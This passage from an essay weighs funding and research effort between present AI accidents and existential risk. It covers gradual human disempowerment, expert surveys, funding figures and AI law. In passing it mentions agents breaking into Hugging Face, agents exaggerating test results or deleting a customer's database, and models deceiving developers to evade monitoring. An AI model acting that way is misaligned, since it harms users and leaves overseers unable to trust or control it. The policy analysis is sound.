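They start by asking why economies and governments serve people at all. Part of the answer is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. The rest is that these systems need people to do the work. Companies mostly produce what people want because people earn the money to pay for it. Wages have made up around 60% of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Governments need workers, soldiers and taxpayers. The influence people get from being needed is easy to overlook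 because every society so far has had it. Even the worst governments in history depended on human labour, which put some limit on how badly they could treat everyone.

The argument about work and government has roughly five steps:

1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most jobs, and companies that keep their human staff lose out to those that do not.
2. People earn less of the economy's income, and governments raise more of their revenue from taxes on AI profits.
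3. Governments that no longer depend on their citizens' work have less reason to represent them.
4. People fail to use their remaining votes, savings and bargaining power to reverse this.
5. The loss becomes permanent, and people may eventually be unable to secure even food and energy.

The process could be hard to recognise from economic statistics. The economy might grow quickly, and people might stay rich for a while through investments or a basic income, even as they had less and less say in what the economy produced.

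The fourth step looks like the weakest, because people still have most of their power at that point and a strong reason to use it. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that companies which profit from AI will use their wealth to influence politics and culture, so the institutions people might use to resist will change along with the economy. Someone who wants to protect workers through legislation, for example, will face lobbyists with much larger budgets than before.

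In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) finds the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues inadequate because they include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that would slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and sometimes change direction abruptly. They may also act well before the technology arrives, just as depositors can ruin a healthy bank because they expect it to fail. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval that people bring about by expecting very powerful AI.

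The result depends heavily on this step. If each of the five steps has a 90% chance of happening once the previous one has, the whole sequence has a 59% chance. If the chance that people fail to resist is only 20%, and the others stay the same, the total falls to 13%. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, but Trippenbach and colleagues found that lost jobs are one of the harms that raise people's concern about AI, which gives some reason to expect resistance.

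Resistance might still fail or cause harm itself. Jedlička says "major social conflict" is possible, which could be dangerous in a world with powerful weapons. Kasirzadeh describes a case in which citizens object to surveillance and the government responds with more of it. So Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt a smooth slide into powerlessness, but he does not show that the alternatives are safe.

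Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment, and that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough. If they are right, people who work on labour policy or democratic reform are already working on existential risk, while people who work on reward hacking could succeed completely and still not prevent a catastrophe.

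### Common ground and its limits

Several writers have tried to unite AI safety researchers with those who study present harms, a field often called AI ethics. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that the two concerns are linked because choices about technology limit later ones. A country that creates an agency to audit hiring software will have inspectors and legal powers it can adapt if more dangerous systems appear. If it lets companies audit themselves instead, it may find that policy hard to reverse.

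Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed in 2021 that the two groups should support the same policies without first agreeing on why. Candidates include audits of algorithms and limits on military AI. Much ordinary politics works this way, and it can get a law passed, but the reasons matter again when someone has to fill in the details. A law that simply requires "audits" leaves someone else to decide what kind of auditor to hire. An auditor who looks for discrimination needs records of how a system treated different applicants, while one who looks for signs of scheming needs access to the model and its reasoning.

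Another model comes from industry, where risk managers routinely plan for likely small losses and unlikely large ones together. A chemical company has to prevent spills this year and prepare for changes that could put it out of business in twenty years. Its managers plot each danger by likelihood and impact, then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, insure against it or stop the activity that causes it. Using this method for AI would at least make people state how likely they think extinction is and what they would do about it. It would not resolve their disagreements, and some critics consider the choice of which dangers to include a political decision.

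Krakovna called people who care about the safety of present and future AI "natural allies", but some people who focus on present harms do not want an alliance. The linguist Emily Bender has said that those who warn about extinction are not natural allies. Müller and Spielkamp are open to borrowing methods such as forecasting, but they consider real dialogue impossible as long as one side's calculations always give extinction more weight than anything else. Their description fits a strict version of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. It is less fair to someone like Price, who wants attention to both kinds of risk and whose argument does not depend on trillions of future people.

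Harding and Kirk-Giannini go furthest by arguing for a single field. They would have the same journals publish research on bias and catastrophe, companies merge their separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders stop requiring applicants to mention existential risk. One of their reasons is that a language model's hate speech and bomb-making instructions both come from its training data, so researchers who study one should know about the other.

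They also consider the worry that a merged field would neglect catastrophes. They reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it proved the best way to reduce harm, though they suspect it won't. Someone who accepts Price's principle may well expect that it will, so the merged field would have to settle the same disagreement each time it awarded a grant.

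## How to divide effort between present accidents and AGI risk

A funder or research manager has to decide where the next million dollars or the next researcher should go, and that depends partly on what other people are already doing. They can make this decision without settling whether the whole continuity claim is true.

Charities that compare very different problems often use three criteria. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already gets. Multiplied together, they give the value of an extra dollar:

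*good per extra dollar = (good per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per 1% increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra dollar)*

An extra $10 million is a 10% increase for a field that has $100 million and a 1% increase for one that has $1 billion. Extra money can therefore be poorly spent on a huge problem if many people already work on it. Hardly anyone denies that human extinction would score very high on scale, so most of the argument is about the other two criteria.

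### A model of the next unit of effort

Suppose a unit of work aimed directly at AGI yields *R* in reduced AGI risk. The same unit spent on present accidents yields a present benefit, *b*, and also a share *t* of *R*, because some of what researchers learn will carry over to stronger systems. Work on present accidents is the better choice when *b + tR* is greater than *R*, or in other words when:

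*b > (1 − t)R*

If *R* is 10 and *t* is 0.6, *b* must be greater than 4. If *t* is only 0.1, *b* must be greater than 9. Someone who cannot choose between the two values of *t* can use their average, 0.35, so *b* must be greater than 6.5. These numbers are only illustrative, and the experiments on transfer so far suggest that *t* varies widely between methods.

The formula also relies on an unstated moral judgement, because *b* and *R* must be in the same units. Someone has to decide how many wrongful arrests or erased hard drives matter as much as a tiny change in the chance of extinction.

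One popular argument implies that *t* is close to 1. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, AI can threaten humanity's existence only with the help of human frailty, such as carelessness or greed, and people already have other reasons to reduce frailty, so there is little need to spend much on AGI scenarios specifically. The last step is weak, and Swoboda and colleagues consider it open to debate. A house fire needs oxygen, but fire brigades don't try to remove oxygen from homes. Even if frailty is necessary for a catastrophe, it may be much harder to reduce than some other necessary condition, such as an agent's access to the internet.

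The rule applies only to the next unit. As people do more of one kind of work, they use up its best opportunities, and this tends to favour a mixture. In the following invented example, the first unit of direct work is worth 10, and the first unit of work on present accidents is worth 7 (with *b* = 3 and *t* = 0.4):

| Unit | Direct work on AGI risk | Work on present accidents, including what carries over |
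|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 7 |
| Second | 8 | 6 |
| Third | 6 | 5 |
| Fourth | 4 | 4 |
| Fifth | 2 | 3 |

A funder with five units gets a value of 30 by spending them all on direct work, 25 by spending them all on present accidents, and 37 by spending three on direct work and two on present accidents. Spending all five on whichever kind of work looked better at the start would lose almost a fifth of the possible value.

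### What companies would fix anyway

A funder should count only what would not have happened without the money. If *R* is 10, *t* is 0.6 and *b* is 8, a unit of work on present accidents yields 14. But if there is an 80% chance that a company would have made the same improvement anyway, the expected gain is only 2.8, less than the 10 from direct work that nobody else would have done.

Companies have good reasons to fix faults that their customers can see. A company whose coding agent deletes a customer's database will probably lose that customer. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei has said that businesses want models that are easily controlled and understood.

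The incentive is much weaker when a fault is hard to see or hurts someone else. An agent that exaggerates its test results may please its user for months. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had not released, so no customer could have complained about it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists, who considered AI users and the affected public most vulnerable to AI's risks, but developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them. Economists call this moral hazard. A developer that slows down to take precautions pays the full cost, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

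Amodei replied to Kaufman in 2017 that safety research would still be underfunded, because its benefits are greatest in the long run. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, he added that there were many more promising research directions than researchers, so people's interests strongly influenced what they explored.

The economic argument in this reply still seems sound. A company cannot charge for preventing a catastrophe, especially one that a competitor's model would have caused. But the argument supports only safety research whose benefits are delayed or shared. It gives a charity little reason to pay for repairs that customers are already demanding, and it supports theoretical work on AGI at least as well as it supports Amodei's own experiments.

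Anthropic, Amodei's company, now faces the same problem. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus for investors did not disclose how much the company spends on safety research. The prospectus said that the returns on this research were unclear and that the research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled people. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the public version, concludes that the company will not slow its development of more powerful models unless the rest of the industry does too. Where companies will not slow down alone, a law or an agreement between them may achieve more than another research grant.

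### Whether it is too early

The computer scientist Andrew Ng reportedly said in 2015 that worrying about existential risk from AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) repeats the comparison and makes a fuller case for it. The article accepts that a superintelligent system with badly specified goals would be extremely risky, but argues that researchers and governments should spend most of their time on more urgent harms because such systems are remote and resources are limited. It also says that research on present misalignment should provide clues about the distant kind, which is a version of the continuity claim.

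A sensible reason to spend money later is that people will know more about what AGI looks like and can target the money better. Someone who had tried to make AGI safe in 1990 would probably have studied the wrong kind of system.

But the conclusion depends on having plenty of time, and that assumption has become harder to defend. In July 2025, Brookings saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Fourteen months later, Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that Claude led 26% of the research and development inside Anthropic, up from 1% in March, although none of the work was fully autonomous.

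Shorter timelines make safety work more urgent, as Amodei told Kaufman. He thought the risk would be much higher if AGI needed only extensions of existing methods and a lot of scaling, because researchers would have less time to catch up on specifying goals. Shorter timelines probably also raise *t*, since a system built in three years is likely to resemble present systems more than one built in thirty.

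Short timelines strengthen the case for work on AGI risk in general, but they reduce the value of slow research, including the long theoretical programmes that opponents of the continuity claim have often favoured. If there is a 60% chance that AGI arrives within five years, a theory that takes ten years to develop has at most a 40% chance of being ready in time, while a monitoring tool that takes one year will very probably be ready.

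*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts, held in 2023 and early 2024. Two of them thought researchers should concentrate on the possibility that human-level AI will come from present methods, however likely that is, because it is the only version anyone can study. McLean compares this to watching for a truck coming towards you even though heart disease is more likely to kill you. This is a good argument about tractability, but it would also justify ignoring any danger that nobody yet knows how to study.

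Waiting has another disadvantage. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of AI development that treats safety knowledge as a stock that reduces the danger at every later stage. Knowledge gained early therefore protects against more of the remaining risk, and in most versions of the model it is best to do a larger share of the safety research early. This result assumes that early knowledge still applies to later systems, so it is less relevant to someone who thinks *t* is low.

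### How much weight to give extreme outcomes

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models how much society should pay to avoid an AI catastrophe. The estimate is at least 10% of total consumption every year, even if the risk is as low as Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, believes. Actual spending on AI safety is close to 0%.

That suggests the world spends too little, but it doesn't show which project a funder should support. In the model, the payment removes the risk completely, while a real project removes a small and unknown part of it. Suppose a $100 million programme reduces the chance of extinction, but no experiment can show whether the reduction is one in a million or one in ten billion. If it is one in a million, then with 8 billion people alive the programme saves 8,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each, which would be a bargain for a rich country's health service. If it is one in ten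 billion, the programme costs $125 million per life, and almost any hospital would be a better use of the money.

Counting future generations makes the first programme look even better and can make the second look worthwhile, but it also makes the answer depend more on a number nobody can measure. One reasonable response is to avoid staking the whole budget on a single estimate. Coefficient Giving, the charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, pays for work on global health and farm animal welfare as well as AI safety. A funder that divides its budget like this will do worse than one that guesses *R* correctly, but it will avoid the worst results of guessing wrong.

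Expert opinion does not settle the size of the risk either, partly because surveys define catastrophe differently. The specialists whom Saeri and colleagues consulted in late 2025 rated 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments continued as they were. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion or similarly grave harm to society. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Reading the 10% figure as a forecast of deaths on that scale would overstate the tournaments' estimates by a factor of about 30 to 1,000.

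*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with safety research are also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. They may be unconcerned because they have not read the arguments, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about safety. The survey results fit both explanations, so they are a weak reason to ignore either group.

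### Where the money and people go

Funding for AI safety has grown very quickly. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), Coefficient Giving cites shorter timelines as one of its main reasons for spending more. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares Coefficient Giving with other funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is financed mainly by the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn. Staff numbers come from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which adds up the full-time equivalents at known organisations.

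| | Earlier | More recent |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving: technical AI safety, security and building up the field | $168 million (2024), $351 million (2025) | over $1 billion (expected, 2026) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, mostly for existential risk from AI | $35 million (2025) | $64 million (2026) |
| People working on technical AI safety | 300 (2022) | 600 (2025) |
| People working on policy, governance and advocacy | 100 (2022) | 500 (2025) |

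The headcount is probably too low. Several readers pointed out that it leaves out many academics who work on safety outside safety organisations. It also includes only 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic.

No comparable total exists for present accidents, and one would be hard to work out because it would have to include much of the ordinary testing and repair at every company that sells an AI product. The AGI safety figures also cover more than direct work on AGI, since most of the technical staff in the count study existing language models. The active groups labelled "agent foundations", the kind of theory that Kaufman associated with MIRI, had eight people in total. Such neglect is a strong reason to add the next researcher there, although the work's tractability remains as doubtful as it was in 2017.

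Growth this fast should also lower the value of each extra dollar. Under the common assumption that every doubling of the budget does the same amount of good, a dollar added to Coefficient Giving's budget in 2026 does about a third as much good as one added in 2025. Coefficient Giving says staff time is now the main limit on its impact. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars but have too few advisers to find projects. A new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Someone who could do that job well may do more good by taking it than by making a large donation.

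Small projects can still be short of money. Manifund describes a $1 million round that drew 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33. So a donor with $30,000 can still find good projects to fund in a field where a foundation might struggle to spend $100 million well.

However, charities no longer control the largest resources. Soni reports that in a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. The figure is conservative because the company classified work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. If 6% of that went to safety, Anthropic spent roughly $360 million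 on safety computing in six months, about as much as Coefficient Giving committed in all of 2025. The comparison is very rough because one week may not be typical and some of the internal use was not research.

Others have promised or asked for far more than 6%. Gan notes that in 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on aligning superintelligence, and that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wanted at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its own figures to change if developers agreed to slow down together.

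In Gan's model, a developer divides its computing power between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. More safety research therefore leaves less for one of the other two, but it doesn't have to reduce work on present accidents. Taking computing power from customers worsens their service immediately, while taking it from capability research delays better models. Which does less harm depends partly on how much already goes to research. Research becomes the better source once it uses more than about 64% of the computing power, and Gan finds that one leading developer uses at least 73% for things other than serving paying customers.

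In the main scenario, shifting computing power from customers to early safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. The starting probabilities and the effect of safety research on the danger are assumptions, so the results don't show what a real developer would achieve. Even if those assumptions are wrong, it still matters where the effort comes from. A million dollars moved from building more powerful models to fixing present accidents could reduce both kinds of harm.

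### What experts would put first

The specialists in Saeri and colleagues' survey did not favour one side of the dispute. The five risks they rated most severe were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Their average scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, so the order means very little. No risk was among the top three concerns of more than 27% of the specialists.

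They also estimated how far practical, cost-effective precautions would help, which is a rough guide to tractability:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 as things were | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |

On these figures, precautions most reduce the risk from competition between developers, which laws and agreements can address more directly than technical research. But each specialist had to imagine what the precautions would be, and Saeri and colleagues warn that risks that started with higher ratings had further to fall. Even with precautions, inequality and unemployment, which many people regard as a present harm, had an estimated 11% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 9% for misalignment.

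The most detailed guide to choosing between research projects is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025). Earlier overviews, such as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), listed research topics without ranking them. O'Brien and colleagues asked 53 experts to rate the importance and tractability of 105 research areas from 1 to 5, then multiplied the two ratings to rank the areas. An area was important if solving it would greatly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring clear progress.

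Forecasting which abilities will appear as models grow ranked first, with a perfect 5 for importance, but only three people rated it. Two other areas near the top have more trustworthy results. Sixteen people rated the search for abilities that models hide or that nobody has measured, giving it 4.38 for importance and 4.25 for tractability. Nine people rated the monitoring of AI agents, giving it 4.67 and 4.22. Mathematical theory about how neural networks learn ranked near the bottom.

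The highest-ranked projects examine current models for failures that would matter most in stronger ones, so they do not belong clearly to either side. This is roughly what Amodei recommended in 2016, and the ranking supports his view of where research should start. However, these experts were not asked whether present accidents and catastrophes have the same causes.

The ranking has two biases that a funder should correct for. Its definition of tractability lowers the score of anything that needs more than two years or $10 million. For example, controlling who can access a model scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for one new alignment organisation, so it could afford projects that looked impractical in the survey. The ranking also doesn't account for how neglected each area is, and a popular area may already have most of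 the people it can use.

### Where the law draws the line

The EU's AI Act divides regulatory effort between two sets of duties. One depends on what a system is for. Software that screens job applicants, marks exams or helps to decide who gets a loan usually counts as high-risk, however simple it is. Its provider has to manage the risks, check the quality of the data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

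The other set depends on how powerful a model is. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must also reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The EU's code of practice for these developers lists loss of control among the risks they must assess.

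The duties for powerful models have applied since 2 August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start a year later, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products such as medical devices. The EU's rules on extreme risks have therefore taken effect before many of its rules on ordinary ones. This order is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks present harms should come first, although the official reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready, which is unrelated to fear of extinction.

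California's SB 53 deals only with extreme risks. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's figure, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

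One part of SB 53 comes close to writing the continuity claim into law. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The law thus treats a small failure as a possible warning of a large one, which BP failed to do with the overfilled tower at Texas City.

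Training computation is a convenient threshold because a developer can calculate it before release, but it is only a proxy for danger. It does not reflect how many copies of a model are running, which made a large difference in the attack on Hugging Face. A biased hiring tool can fall far below both thresholds and still harm thousands of people, so a law with only a computation threshold would not cover it.

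In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Fraud and child abuse are present harms, so the change did not simply prioritise future risks. The institute also still works on misalignment. It runs the Alignment Project, which has more than £27 million according to Manifund, and its testers continue to look for cheating.
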